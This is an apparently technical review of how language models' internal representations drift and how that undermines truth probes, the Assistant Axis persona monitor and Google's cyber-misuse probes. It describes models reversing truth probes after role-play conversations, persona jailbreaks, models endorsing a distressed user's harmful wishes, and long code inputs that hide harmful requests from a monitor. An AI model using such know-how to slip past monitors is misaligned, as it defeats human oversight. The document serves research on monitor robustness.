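D is the rate at which the squared angle grows per update. Halving the learning rate slows drift by a factor of eight. With 30 represented dimensions, increasing the input from 50 to 80 dimensions makes drift 2.5 times as fast. In a two-layer supervised network, some drift remains even without irrelevant inputs, and its rate depends on the fourth power of the weight decay, a setting that penalises large weights.

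Random synaptic changes unrelated to learning add ησ²(m − 1)/4 to D, where σ is the strength of the noise. They rotate the code equally fast in all directions, whereas learning noise generally favours some directions. When Pashakhanloo trained networks on images of handwritten digits, drift from learning first increased with the size of the code, m, then fell to zero when m reached n, because the network had no part of the input left to ignore. With strong synaptic noise, drift kept increasing with m.

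These formulas describe linear networks that have finished learning and see a constant mix of data. Language models rarely reach that state, so the formulas are better for identifying what might affect drift than for predicting its rate.

Another proposed cause of drift is the need to store new memories alongside old ones. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) trained an image classifier on 20 tasks in sequence and tracked how it represented images from the first. When they mixed stored examples of old tasks into later training (replay), the classifier stayed accurate on the first task, but its representations of those images changed a little more with every new task. Later layers changed faster than earlier ones. A recurrent network that learned 18 tasks with replay stayed at least 95% accurate on almost all of them, but the correlation between its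 first and last activity patterns on the same trials fell to 0.59.

On this account, the speed of drift depends on how much the network learns and on how it protects old knowledge. A method that strongly penalised changes to important weights nearly froze the classifier's representations, and the classifier learned later tasks poorly. Si and Qin also added a penalty for moving the first task's representations during replay. Strengthening this penalty reduced drift without harming accuracy on the first task, but it lowered accuracy on new tasks. They caution that a different penalty might suppress drift with less harm to new tasks. The result suggests that developers who hold a model's representations still to keep a probe valid could make the model harder to improve.

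### External probes on a changing model

A language model in training is a clearer example of a co-adapting readout than any brain area recorded so far. Gradient descent adjusts all of a model's trainable layers using the same error, whereas the idea that downstream brain areas adjust to drift is still a hypothesis. A model's behaviour can therefore, in principle, stay stable while its code changes, and *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) reports both together during training.

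The same algebra shows why stable behaviour says little about a probe. Let a be the direction that a later layer reads. The model's output stays the same if

(a + Δa)·(x + Δx) = a·x

Training favours changes that satisfy this equation because its loss depends on the output. The loss does not include the probe's score, p·(x + Δx), so training does not correct drift in that score. If drift stays in the null space of a, only the part of the score that comes from p's component along a is protected. A probe can easily have other components, since fitting picks any direction that separates the labels, whether or not later layers use it. If a itself changes, even a probe that exactly matched the model's own readout will become outdated.

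The analogy with brains is weaker in other respects. Developers usually update a model to change its behaviour, which van der Veldt and colleagues would class as learning, not drift. The analogy fits best for abilities that an update was meant to leave unchanged, such as performance on the first task in Si and Qin's experiment.

Simple two-layer theories also leave out the residual stream, which many layers of a transformer read from. To move a signal to a new direction, training would have to adjust every later layer that uses it, which may make the signal more stable than these theories predict. This is unlikely to prevent drift altogether, because Si and Qin's image classifier drifted despite having residual connections.

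Developers can measure Δx directly because they know when an update happens, can record every unit without confusing it with its neighbours, and can run identical text through the old and new versions. Neuroscientists, by contrast, have to separate Δx from changes in arousal and movement.

### Changing activity with fixed weights

Most of these theories attribute drift to changing weights, so they can't explain drift within a conversation, when a model's weights are fixed and its activations depend only on the tokens so far. Starting a new conversation with the same text restores the old activations, apart from small numerical differences, whereas drift in the brain accumulates even when the animal sees the same thing again.

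The network that Haimerl and Machens simulated is a closer parallel, because its synapses are fixed. Its output y tracks an input x, and neuron n fires when

dₙ·(x − y)

reaches that neuron's threshold. Each spike moves y back towards x along the neuron's fixed direction dₙ. Changing a neuron's excitability changes its threshold, and therefore how much error builds up before it fires, but dₙ stays the same. This is why the network's own readout stayed accurate. A decoder fitted on one day learns from the neurons' preferences on that day, which depend partly on their neighbours' thresholds, so it misses the fixed directions. A decoder fitted to many simulated days recovered much of the lost accuracy.

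In *Drift of neural ensembles driven by slow fluctuations of intrinsic excitability*, changes in excitability also change the connections between neurons, and the output neuron that decodes the memory has plastic synapses.

A language model could behave like Haimerl and Machens's network, with the context changing which activations are strong while later layers read the same fixed directions. In that case, fitting a probe on varied contexts should help it find those directions. But attention and the feed-forward networks also let later layers treat the same activation differently depending on the rest of the text, as if their weights were a function w(c) of the context c. The model could then behave consistently while a signal moves between directions, much as it would with a readout that learns, but without any change to its weights. A linear probe applies the same w in every context, and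 if the signal moves far enough, no single w will work for all of them.

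## Replayed conversations: when truth probes reverse

Replaying a prewritten conversation changes a model's context but not its weights. Researchers put the conversation in the context, formatted as though the model had written its own side, and then ask a question. Any change in the activations for that question must come from the text before it. Lampinen and colleagues did this with Google's open Gemma 3 models, running their main experiments on the 27-billion-parameter version. They asked the same questions before any conversation (turn 0) and again after each turn, meaning a user message and the reply to it.

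### Scoring both answers to a question

The researchers ran each question twice, once with "Yes" supplied as the model's reply and once with "No", and recorded the activation at the answer token. This let them score false answers, including ones the model would never have given.

A probe at this position can easily tell "Yes" from "No", so it would look accurate if most true answers were "Yes". To prevent this, the researchers had a language model write the questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was true, and they checked the results by hand. This split the true answers evenly between "Yes" and "No", so a probe that detected only the word would do no better than chance.

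The probe was a logistic regression trained on 90% of a set of generic questions, such as basic science facts, and tested on the rest. A separate set, not used in training, covered the topic of each conversation, with questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences).

Lampinen and colleagues summarise the probe's scores with a margin:

margin = Σᵢ [s(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − s(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

Here, s is the probe's score before conversion to a probability, aᵢ⁺ is the true answer to question qᵢ, and aᵢ⁻ is the false one. The margin is positive when true answers score higher overall and negative when false ones do.

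Like AUROC, the margin does not change when every score shifts by the same amount, so it can't show whether a threshold still works. In one of the conversations, all answers shifted somewhat in this way, towards the "non-factual" side, but the reversal was still clear.

### Opposite day

The opposite-day script has three turns. In the first, the scripted model refuses to give opposite answers, on the grounds that today is not opposite day. In the next two, it answers that the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica and that the Earth is a million times larger than the sun. After this script, Gemma's own accuracy on generic questions dropped from 99.0% to 11.8%, so it was following the opposite-day instruction most of the time.

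The "factuality" direction reversed during this script, as described at the start. A direction fitted to yes-or-no questions about ethics also reversed. Both reversals appeared in Alibaba's Qwen3 14B too, though with more noise.

To rule out a probe that tracks the expected answer, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a new one to generic questions asked both in an empty context and after the opposite-day script, labelling the true answer as factual in both. A direction that tracks the expected answer would misclassify the opposite-day questions, so the regression must fit a different direction. They used this more robust probe for the longer conversations.

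### General facts hold while the topic reverses

One of the two main conversations comes from an earlier paper and is about whether the model is conscious. Google's Gemini drafted the other, in which the model under study describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Lampinen and colleagues included this second conversation partly because the true answers are less open to dispute than those about consciousness.

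In both conversations, the margin for generic questions stayed roughly where it began, while the margin for questions about the topic became negative. Gemma's answers changed in the same pattern:

| Questions | Empty context | After opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
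| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

Guessing would give 50%, so an accuracy of 0% on questions about chakras means that Gemma consistently chose the false answer. Accuracy also fell a little on questions outside the topic. On questions such as "Are you a large language model?", it fell much more after the conversation in which the model calls itself a god than after the one about consciousness.

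A developer running a routine check with science questions would conclude that the probe was working, even while it was scoring the model's false claims about chakras as factual.

General facts stayed stable partly because of how Lampinen and colleagues chose which layer to probe. They picked the layer where the probe did best on held-out generic questions, and they included the test conversations in that comparison, which favours a layer where the probe still classifies generic facts correctly. This choice can't explain why the topic questions reversed, and the conditions came out in the same order in every layer where factuality was reliably decodable, from about layer 24 onwards. In both conversations, the original probe, trained without opposite-day examples, gave similar results to the probe trained with them.

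### Conversations, arguments and stories

Gemma had not written either conversation. To test whether that mattered, Lampinen and colleagues held the consciousness conversation again with Gemma, changing the user's messages only where Gemma's replies required it. The topic margin reversed in much the same way.

Changes were faster in a scripted debate between two copies of a language model about whether they are conscious. The context presents Gemma as each copy alternately. After a few turns, the margin was switching sign whenever the speaker changed.

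A later exchange can also partly undo a reversal. At the end of the chakra conversation, the researchers added an exchange in which the user says the conversation was an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin for chakra questions moved a long way back but did not become positive. The margin for general facts unexpectedly shrank, but Gemma still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly, so a smaller margin does not necessarily mean worse answers.

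Explicit fiction moved the margins much less than the conversations did. They hardly moved after the model wrote a science-fiction story, at the user's request, about a civilisation living inside the sun. They moved somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model with the same name as the model under test. This suggests that it matters whether the context presents the model as holding a view or as writing about one. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the stories also differ from the conversations in content and in how often the model "speaks".

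The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion version showed little reliable change. Smaller models may make less use of their context. If so, probes could be less stable in better models, although three sizes of one model family are weak evidence for a trend.

### A probe without labels

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a truth direction without being told which statements are true. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. For each pair, the probe gives probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises the average of

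(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second rules out the easy solution of setting both to 0.5.

A method built on consistency can still be misled, because any property that applies to exactly one member of each pair makes this loss small. One such property is "what this character would say", since even a conspiracy theorist can be consistent. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) reviews similar criticisms, including that such a probe may find the view of someone mentioned in the text.

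Lampinen and colleagues ran CCS 100 times on Gemma 3 and kept the 70 runs that classified at least 90% of generic questions correctly in an empty context. After a conversation, these probes were often at or below chance on questions about its topic, as the supervised ones had been. Many also fell below chance on generic questions, which the supervised probe still classified well. So the stability of general facts depends on the probe as well as the model. Directions that agree in an empty context can disagree later, much as decoders that worked equally well on one day's neural recordings diverged over the following weeks.

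### How context turns and stretches a truth vector

A truth score should sometimes change with context. If a prompt says that "four children are playing in some water", the claim that the children are wet should become more credible. Schouten and colleagues tested pairs like this on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Truth probes responded to the relevant sentence, but their scores often also changed after an unrelated sentence or a string of random characters.

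Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured the change directly, without a fixed probe. They told a model to support a statement or to refute it, and recorded the activation just before its answer began. Subtracting the activation for the false response from the one for the true response gives a truth vector v for that statement. They did this with a relevant document in the prompt (v_c) and without one (v_n), and compared the two vectors' directions and lengths:

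cos θ = (v_c · v_n) / (‖v_c‖ ‖v_n‖), r = ‖v_c‖ / ‖v_n‖

If a probe's direction lies along v_n, adding the document multiplies the margin the probe measures by r cos θ. With r = 1.34 and θ = 60°, for example, the margin falls to 67% of its original value. A longer vector can offset some of the rotation, but once θ exceeds 90° the margin is negative at any length.

In all four models tested, the two vectors were close to perpendicular in early layers. Probes are usually inaccurate there, so a "truth direction" means little. The angle then fell sharply, but not to zero, and in later layers it levelled off or rose again.

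| Model | Layer where the angle starts to fall | Layer with the smallest angle | Length ratio r in the final layer, across eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, 3B | 14–16 | 20–25 | 0.95–1.26 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 14–16 | 20–25 | 0.98–1.13 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | about 9 | about 15 | 1.01–1.34 |
| Mistral Nemo, 12B | about 9 | about 15 | 0.85–1.18 |

Adarsh and colleagues conclude that context generally increases the separation between true and false. In the final layer, this holds clearly only for Llama, where the vector grew by a statistically significant amount in seven of the eight datasets. The other models gave mixed results.

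They also replaced the relevant documents with random ones, ranging from meaningless characters to Wikipedia paragraphs. In the two larger models, relevant documents usually turned the vector further than random ones did. In the two smaller models, relevance mainly affected the vector's length. They suggest that larger models, with more dimensions, have more room to give different contexts their own directions. But each group had only two models, and all four came from different developers, so size may not be the cause.

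Documents that contradicted what a model had learned in training turned the vector more than documents that agreed with it. In Llama's final layer, the contradicting documents turned the vector 13° to 22° further than random text. Similarly, in Gemma, the largest changes were on the subjects that the conversation disputed.

Adarsh and colleagues describe truth vectors that rotate, but they don't report reversals like those in the replayed conversations. Their contexts were documents such as fact-checks, film synopses and legal bills. Like the stories that had little effect on Gemma, these documents don't present the model as holding a view.

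Their angles may also understate how much the truth direction moves. Each vector compares an instruction to support a statement with an instruction to refute it, so it partly reflects the instruction rather than the statement's truth. That part is present with and without the document, which makes the two vectors look more alike. In Gemma's margin, by contrast, the effect of the answer word cancels out because the questions are balanced. Another weakness is that the analysis kept only statements for which a model followed every instruction. With a document in the prompt, Llama did so for only about half of the contradicting cases.

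### Role, belief or expected answer

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a belief shift as a change in what a model states or does after context accumulates. Gemma's beliefs about chakras shifted by that definition, but it is harder to say whether anything inside the model that deserves to be called a belief also shifted.

Lampinen and colleagues don't think the model's beliefs are changing, and prefer to say that its representations adapt to the role it is playing. Their best evidence is the argument between two copies of the model, because something that reverses with each change of speaker hardly counts as a belief. A replayed script also changes the representations about as much as a conversation the model took part in, which supports their interpretation.

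But playing a role does not always reverse a truth probe. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used system prompts to make Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures, such as Darwin. A truth probe scored false claims that the figure would have believed slightly higher than other false claims, but still as false. The position of the statements probably doesn't explain why this result differs from Gemma's. Most of the scores were for statements in the user's message, whereas Gemma's were for its own answers, but Sturgeon and colleagues found much the same when they placed the statements in the model's reply. A more likely explanation is that a system prompt only assigns a role, while the replayed conversations show the model arguing for its claims turn after turn. No experiment has yet varied only this difference.

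In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) looked for the process inside the model by fitting one factuality direction to activations from Llama 3.1 8B under an instruction to be honest and another under an instruction to lie. The two directions were nearly parallel where true and false statements first separated, perpendicular in the middle layers, and almost opposite in the later ones. The same happened when the researchers instructed the model to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, and on a task with no falsehood in it, in which the model had to swap left and right to describe a scene from another person's position. In this account, the model first retrieves the fact and then transforms it into the answer the prompt calls for. The truth remains easy to decode throughout, but the direction that encodes it changes.

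This account doesn't fully match the Gemma results, where the reversal was already present in the first layers at which factuality could be decoded. The two studies used different models and different kinds of prompt, and either difference might explain the mismatch. A conversation could also affect an earlier step in the model's processing than an explicit instruction to lie does.

That leaves the possibility that the probe never measured truth. Training on opposite day rules out a probe that simply tracks the expected answer, but it doesn't rule out one that tracks what the current speaker holds to be true. Take a question whose true answer is "No":

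| Context | True answer | Expected answer | What the speaker holds to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | No | No | No |
| Opposite day | No | Yes | No |
| Chakra conversation | No | Yes | Yes |

The sturdier probe was fitted in the first two contexts, where the true answer and the speaker's view are the same; they differ only in the third. A probe that had learned the speaker's view would therefore pass every check on opposite day and then reverse on chakras, as this one did. Jayabahu (2026) argues in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that a truth probe can score below chance for this kind of reason even when the truth can still be decoded.

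von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, offer some evidence on whether better training data can separate truth from the speaker's view. They prompted models to adopt 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and placed both true and false replies under the same persona prompt. On Gemma 3 27B, a probe built by contrasting honest with untruthful instructions had an AUROC of 0.982 when true replies came from the ordinary assistant and false ones from the persona. It dropped to 0.201 when both appeared under the persona prompt. The researchers' own probe, whose training included questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, went only from 0.945 to 0.900.

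That training closely resembles the opposite-day training, and the model is the same, yet this probe mostly kept working while the other reversed. One difference is that von Klinski and colleagues tested single replies after a short persona prompt and left longer conversations to future work. Another is that they read the activation at the end of the reply instead of at the answer word. Even their probe performed worse on fiction that the model knows well. When the persona was a British wizard from the world of Harry Potter, the probe's AUROC on Gemma 3 27B was 0.693.

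On this evidence, I would not call the reversals a change of belief, and role-play describes when they happen better than it explains them.

### How far the evidence reaches

Lampinen and colleagues tested only a handful of conversations, because each one needs its own set of questions, and they chose dramatic ones. Their results show that a truth probe can reverse, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. The answers about consciousness are also open to dispute, so the chakra conversation is the clearer case.

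There is less evidence for properties other than truth. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) fitted a separate "agreement" direction at each turn of a discussion and found that neighbouring turns had the most similar directions. This suggests gradual change rather than a sudden reversal. But some of the directions may have been fitted to as few as five examples of agreement or disagreement, so part of the difference between turns could be noise.

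It is also unclear whether the direction that reversed in Gemma helps produce its answers. The probe reads the activation after the answer, too late to have influenced it. Asking the question may also change the role the model is playing. In a separate test at the token before the answer, Lampinen and colleagues steered along a related direction and found that its effect reversed after the chakra conversation but not after the one about consciousness.

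Yang and colleagues came closer to a causal test. They copied the average output of selected attention heads (the parallel units in an attention step) from runs in which Llama lied into runs in which it was honest. Copying just a few heads in the middle layers pushed the answers towards lying and rotated the factuality direction. Copying the same number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. They point out that this shows the rotation and the lie have a common cause, but not that the rotation produces the lie.

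## Simulated conversations: movement away from the assistant persona

If a conversation can change the role a model plays, developers may want to measure the role directly instead of noticing the change when a truth probe reverses. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) propose a direction that measures how close a model is to its default character, the helpful assistant it is trained to play. They call movement away from this character "persona drift". To look for drift, they had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) hold live conversations with simulated users.

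### From 275 roles to one direction

The researchers listed 275 roles, such as reviewer, bard and ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each. They asked the model the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 responses per role. The questions invite different answers from different characters, for example about people who take credit for others' work. A second language model judged whether each response played the role fully, partly or not at all. The researchers dropped the responses that did not play the role and averaged the activations over the tokens of the rest. Each role got one vector, or two if it had enough full and partial responses.

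They then ran a principal component analysis on each model's 377 to 463 role vectors. This method finds the direction along which the vectors differ most, then the next such direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. The first component had fantastical characters at one end and evaluators and consultants at the other. The roles' positions along it were similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. On a scale where the role vectors run from 0 to 1 along each component, the default assistant was 0.03 from one end of the first component and at least 0.27 from either end of each of the next nine.

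The Assistant Axis, v, is the average activation when the model answers the questions as itself, minus the average of the role vectors for full role-play. It points roughly the same way as the first component, with a cosine above 0.71 in the middle layer of each model. Lu and colleagues recommend using this difference of means because the first component may mean something else in another model. In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, the first component did not clearly separate assistant-like roles from the rest.

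Steering experiments showed that the axis affects behaviour, at least after short prompts. Pushing activations away from the assistant end made the models more likely to claim a human name and a birthplace, or to call themselves something like "Echo". Stronger pushes often produced mystical prose. Pushing towards the assistant end made the models less likely to comply with jailbreaks that assign a harmful persona.

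### Four kinds of conversation

The simulated users asked for help with coding or writing, talked about emotional problems as they might with a therapist, or discussed the nature of AI. For each of the four domains, the researchers wrote five user profiles and had a model generate 20 topics per profile, which gave 100 conversations per domain, each up to 15 turns long. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each played the user in a full set. The model under study had no system prompt. For every turn, the researchers averaged the activations of its reply and projected the average onto the axis.

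In coding and writing conversations, the models mostly stayed within the range typical of the assistant. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they moved towards the role-playing end, whichever model played the user. Gemma also moved in some writing conversations, probably because users asked for particular creative voices, and Llama moved furthest when the subject was AI.

The averages fall fairly smoothly, but individual conversations may not. Suppose 100 conversations each drop suddenly from 10 to 0, with ten of them dropping at each turn from 1 to 10. The average then falls by 1 per turn, although no conversation changed gradually. When the researchers repeated the measurement with the first principal component, therapy and philosophy conversations often either declined or started lower, and some writing conversations started low and then rose.

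### Does drift accumulate?

A reply's position on the axis seems to depend largely on the latest user message, although the word "drift" suggests that each turn moves the model a little further. Lu and colleagues converted about 15,000 user messages per model into embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning) and used them to predict the position of the next reply. The latest message explained 53–77% of the variance in position, but only 10% of the variance in the change since the previous reply.

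If every message gave the model a push that lasted, the message should predict the change well. The low figure is about what one would expect with no accumulation at all. Suppose that the latest message explains a share R² of the variance in position and the rest is independent noise. Suppose also that the effects of consecutive messages have a correlation of ρ, because conversations tend to stay on one subject. The latest message then explains this share of the variance in the change:

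(1 − ρ)²R² / [2(1 − ρ)R² + 2(1 − R²)]

With R² = 0.65 and ρ = 0.5, the result is 0.12. It is low because the change also depends on the previous message and the noise in both replies.

This does not rule out accumulation, because users' messages depend on the conversation so far, as Lu and colleagues point out. After ten turns of confiding in a model, a user writes things they would not have written at the start, partly because of how the model replied. The regression also mixes four domains, so some of its success may come from recognising the subject. A better test would send the same message after different conversation histories, as Lampinen and colleagues did with their factual questions.

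Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this for behaviour in *ContextEcho*, using 57 real sessions, mostly programming work with coding agents. They copied a session at some point, asked the copy a question such as which programming language it liked best, and then discarded it. A language model rated how assistant-like the answer was, from 0 to 3. In a comparison of 23 models on one long session, 17 scored at least 0.30 lower after the real session than after meaningless filler of the same length.

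Across all the sessions, the gap was already present a tenth of the way through and then shrank slightly. Shuffled text and text from unrelated sessions had similar effects. These results are evidence against the gap building up slowly, though some models changed only after tens of steps. The size of the effect is less certain, since the average gap across the sessions was 0.165 when scored by the main judge model but indistinguishable from zero when scored by the consensus of two judges. Newer models also varied widely in tests added in September 2026, with a gap of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and almost none for GPT-6.

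These results and the stable coding conversations that Lu and colleagues found can both hold, because the two studies measured different things. A model can give ordinary assistant replies about code and still answer a personal question differently afterwards. Ding and colleagues scored text rather than activations, and steering along the one axis they tried did not restore the scores.

There is some evidence that movement away from the assistant persona can build up over a few turns. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, they found features that are active when the model speaks as a character and almost inactive when it speaks as the assistant. They ran 12 emotional and 12 neutral conversations of ten turns with each model.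 In the emotional conversations, Gemma's feature was strongly active from the first turn, while Llama's started at zero, reached the level typical of role-play by the fourth turn and stayed there. Both features were nearly inactive in the neutral conversations.

The contrast between the two models is weaker than it looks, because Danilov and colleagues chose the emotional prompts for their strong effect on Gemma. Llama's rise is more informative, but the simulated user was told to keep up the emotional tone, so its later messages may have been more provocative than its first.

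Drift from an assigned personality is more clearly linked to conversation length. In work from 2024 that *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reviews, Llama 2 70B moved away from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to itself. The proposed cause is that the model's attention to its system prompt weakens as the conversation grows. This cannot explain the results on the Assistant Axis, because the models in those conversations had no system prompt.

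Movement along the axis is also reversible. In one example, a jailbreak told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and its position on the axis dropped. It returned to the assistant's range after the user asked several ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research. Qwen had consistently complied with earlier unethical requests, but it then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated runs. Most of the evidence therefore fits a model that responds to the current request, and whose position shifts over a conversation mainly when the content of the messages changes.

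### Position and harmful answers

Lu and colleagues next tested whether a model far from the assistant end of the axis is more likely to give harmful answers. They combined the 275 roles with 10 harmless questions to make 2,750 opening turns, and recorded where the model's first reply fell on the axis. They then followed each opening with 440 harmful requests, one at a time.

The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the model went on to give a harmful response. Replies near the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position explains 15–27% of the variation in harmful responses. Much of the remaining variation depends on which character the model is playing. For example, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Distance from the assistant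 end is therefore better understood as a sign that harmful behaviour is possible than as a prediction of it.

In this experiment the models moved along the axis because a prompt assigned them a role. A model that reaches the same position after a long emotional conversation may behave differently. The evidence for that case is a few selected conversations. In one, Qwen encouraged a user's belief that they were awakening an AI, even though the user had said their family was worried. In another, Llama failed to recognise that a distressed user was in danger and endorsed their wish to leave the world behind. Both models had moved far along the axis by then.

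### Activation capping

To keep a model near its default character, Lu and colleagues limit how far its activations can move along the axis. With v scaled to length 1, they replace each activation h with

h − v · min(v·h − τ, 0)

If the projection v·h is at least τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is lower, the formula adds just enough of v to bring the projection up to τ.

In a two-dimensional example with v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 3, the activation h = (1, 0.5) has a projection of 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, which is 2 below τ. The new activation is (1, 0.5) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 2.1), whose projection is 1.32 + 1.68 = 3. The component perpendicular to v stays at −0.5, so whatever the model encodes there does not change. An activation of (5, 2.5) has a projection of 5, which is already above τ, so it stays as it is, whereas ordinary steering would have shifted both activations.

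This operation sets a minimum, although its name suggests a maximum. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses both versions and calls the minimum a "floor" and the maximum a "cap".

To choose τ, Lu and colleagues collected the projections of 912,000 responses from their role and trait experiments and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th gave the best balance between safety and capability. This limit is fairly strict because it is close to the average projection of ordinary assistant replies. If those replies are spread evenly around their average, about half fall below the limit.

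Capping had a useful effect only when they applied it to several neighbouring layers at once, each with its own axis. After trying different depths and numbers of layers, they settled on layers 46–53 of 64 in Qwen and 56–71 of 80 in Llama.

With these settings, harmful responses to 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%. Scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence hardly changed, and a few rose slightly. Many jailbreaks still worked, since they had succeeded 65–89% of the time across the three models without capping, and a 60% reduction would leave 26–35%. Lu and colleagues also chose the settings using the same kinds of jailbreaks and benchmarks they report results on, so performance on new ones may be somewhat worse.

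The jailbreaks are short prompts, so results on them provide little evidence about long conversations. Lu and colleagues therefore replayed their selected long conversations with the same user messages and with capping on throughout. Qwen's replies now hedged statements about AI consciousness, and Llama's replies acknowledged the user's distress and suggested seeking support from other people. These results are encouraging, but they come from very few conversations, and the user's messages did not change in response to the new replies.

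### Whether the axis keeps its meaning

Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, presents the axis as a way to detect when a model begins to drift. This assumes that v means the same at turn 15 as in the single-turn responses used to compute it. A lower projection late in a conversation could mean that the model has left its default character, that it now represents the same character along a different direction, or that the subject of the conversation affects the projection directly.

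The last possibility is serious because role-played answers differ from default ones in style as well as in character. Asking the model to write in a particular voice lowered the projection, even though this is a normal task for an assistant. Danilov and colleagues built a similar axis and found that some features active almost exclusively in story-writing also moved activations towards its role-playing end. They also found that characters keep many of the assistant's own features. One feature, which makes the model validate the user's feelings, was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the assistant and for all four characters tested. Moving along the axis may therefore add a theatrical style without removing the assistant persona.

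Capping improved the later replies in the replayed conversations, but this doesn't prove that the axis still works late in a conversation. Capping was on from the first turn, so those replies also followed a better-behaved history. Switching it on only at turn 10 would separate the effect of capping the later replies from the effect of that history. A more direct test would be to recompute the axis late in a conversation, by asking the original questions there with and without role-play instructions, and compare the new direction with v. Nobody appears to have made this comparison yet.

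The closest test changes the language instead of the length. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, recomputed the axis for Qwen3 32B in 31 languages, using 30 roles and 50 questions. Their English axis successfully replicated the published one, with a cosine of 0.964. The cosine between the English axis and those of other languages ranged from 0.911 (24°) for Spanish to 0.378 (68°) for Swahili, with an average of 0.743 (42°). Two runs in Swahili had a cosine of 0.886 with each other, so noise explains only a small part of Swahili's difference from English. Languages with more text on the web generally had axes closer to the English one, and the same trend appeared in Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B.

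The threshold transferred even less well. In all 30 other languages, Qwen's average default activation fell below the English value of τ, so capping would alter ordinary replies that needed no correction. The low projections are ambiguous, as they are late in a conversation. The model may be less firmly in its assistant role in those languages, as Yoo and colleagues suggest, or the English axis may measure that role poorly.

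Thresholds can cause problems even in English. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested a method that steers activations based on which side of an honesty boundary they fall. In Llama 3.3 70B, ordinary benchmark prompts fell near or below the boundary, and the model's scores dropped.

The direction was more robust as a steering vector. Yoo and colleagues tested a persona-based jailbreak in nine languages, comparing steering along the English axis with steering along each language's own axis. Pushing away from the assistant end with a language's own axis produced harmful help only 2.1 percentage points more often than with the English one. Strong pushes towards the assistant end cut harmful help from 51% to about 23%, with no significant difference between the two axes. A developer who reuses the axis in a new context may therefore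 need to recalibrate the threshold before replacing the direction. The choice of direction can still matter, however. Lu and colleagues found that capping along the first principal component, which is only moderately aligned with the axis, prevented fewer harmful responses than capping along the axis.

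## Tests on long inputs, including a production monitor

A long input can make a monitor fail without changing the role the model plays. Some models now accept a million tokens or more, and a harmful request of a few hundred tokens can be hidden in that much source code. Kramár and colleagues tested this case in the research behind Google's misuse probes for Gemini.

### A million tokens of code

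Their probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is difficult even with short prompts, because a request to exploit a flaw can look much like a request to fix one. The training set had 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and only 41 attacks that spanned several turns. Each probe read activations from a layer halfway through the model.

To build long, harmless test prompts, the researchers took ordinary coding requests and filled the rest of the context with code repositories on related subjects. These prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They built the long attacks similarly, placing the harmful request before the code, after it, or just before the last repository. After they removed attacks that overlapped with the training data, 436 remained.

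They set the probes' thresholds on short prompts, by minimising a weighted error:

E = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here eᵢ is the error rate on one set of prompts. The weight wᵢ is 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about security. False alarms on ordinary traffic have the highest weight because attacks are so rare that even a low false-alarm rate would flag many more harmless users than attackers.

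### Four ways to combine token scores

As before, sⱼ is the probe's score at token j and S is the score for the whole prompt. The mean counts every token equally. An attention probe learns a second direction, q, which determines how much each token counts:

S = Σ aⱼsⱼ / Σ aⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(q·xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the token's activation after a small neural network has transformed it. The maximum rule uses only the highest token score. The rolling-window rule computes an attention-weighted average over each run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average. Except for the linear probes, these designs run several scorers, called heads, in parallel and add their outputs.

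| Probe and rule | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Short attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 6.18% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 3.53% |
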